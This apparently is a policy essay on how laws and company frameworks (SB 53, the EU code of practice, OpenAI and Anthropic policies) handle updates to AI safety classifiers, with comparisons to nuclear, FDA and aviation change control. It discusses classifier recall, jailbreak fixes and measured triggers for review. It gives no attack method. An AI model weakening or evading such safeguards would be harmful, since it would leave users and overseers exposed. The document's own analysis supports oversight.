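California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within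 30 days.

A routine classifier update probably triggers neither duty. The classifier is separate from the frontier model, and a new threshold changes the framework only if the framework specifies thresholds. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company could be in breach if it promised a particular level of protection in its framework and an update reduced protection below that level.

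The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to dealing with the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety chapter lists input and output filters among the possible safeguards. For each model that could pose a systemic risk, the company must explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

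The company has to update its report if it has reason to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, it has to update the report before releasing the change. A careful company could list "recall on known attacks falls below 94%" as one of the conditions, and a classifier update that lowered recall past that point would then trigger a new assessment. But the code doesn't require that condition or set a figure, and the company decides whether a weaker classifier is a material change.

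The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on capabilities and deployment. It covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if they make the earlier report on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. A much weaker classifier could arguably meet the same test, but the framework doesn't mention routine updates or specify how much weaker a safeguard must become to meet it.

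The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both triggers concerned the model. For its stricter safeguards, Anthropic also had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly. That requirement encourages fast classifier updates, but the policy did not require testing fixes for side effects. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around periodic Risk Reports. A report can describe the classifier in use at the time, but a company may change its classifier several times before the next report.

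SB 53 and the EU code also do little to protect users whose harmless requests a new classifier blocks. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk and the code's safety chapter covers systemic risk, so a tenfold rise in false positives would not trigger a review under either. The FDA's approach is broader because a manufacturer has to show that a device remains effective as well as safe.

### Whether AI companies should adopt these regimes

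Attackers are the strongest reason to doubt that this kind of change control would suit AI safety classifiers. A nuclear engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail because the pump doesn't behave differently when the plant installs a new valve. Attackers adapt to changes in a classifier, so its recall last month may be a poor guide to its recall after somebody publishes a new jailbreak. Requiring outside approval for each fix would give attackers more time to use the jailbreak.

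A predetermined plan avoids much of this delay because the approval comes first. But a plan can't define acceptance tests for an attack that nobody has imagined, so AI companies might often need an emergency exception. Nuclear regulation has one. Another US rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant depart from its licence conditions when that is immediately necessary to protect the public, with the approval of at least a licensed senior operator. An AI company could likewise release an urgent fix first and complete the full evaluation within a few days.

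Frequent updates are a second difficulty. An operator that changes a pump twice in ten years can write a long evaluation each time. A company that retrains its classifier every week would have to write 52 a year, and its engineers might start copying the previous one.

But software can produce much of the evidence for each update. People would still have to label samples, but they would need to write a full evaluation only when a result fell outside the agreed limits. This would make weekly updates manageable, though still expensive.

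Critics can also point out that safety classifiers have no agreed limit on errors. Nuclear plants have legal limits on radiation doses, but no law specifies whether a biology classifier should catch 90% or 99% of dangerous requests, or how many students it may wrongly block.

The FDA has no single error limit for all AI devices either. Each manufacturer proposes acceptance criteria for its own product, and the FDA decides whether they are good enough. AI companies could likewise start by setting a limit on how much worse a new version can be than a fixed earlier one. This would prevent an unnoticed decline, though it wouldn't settle whether the earlier version was good enough.

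The 737 MAX is evidence that formal review can fail. An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and Boeing didn't identify MCAS as one.

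In 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. If "substantial" classifier changes required strict review, an AI company would have the same incentive to describe retraining as routine.

The company would have less room for this if measured effects triggered the review. A rule could require a full review whenever an update changes more than a fifth of flagged decisions, doubles the flag rate for any large group of users, or misses a known type of attack that the old version caught. These thresholds would be arbitrary at first, and a company could still choose groups and test attacks that favor it. An outside reviewer would therefore need the logs as well as the company's description of the change.
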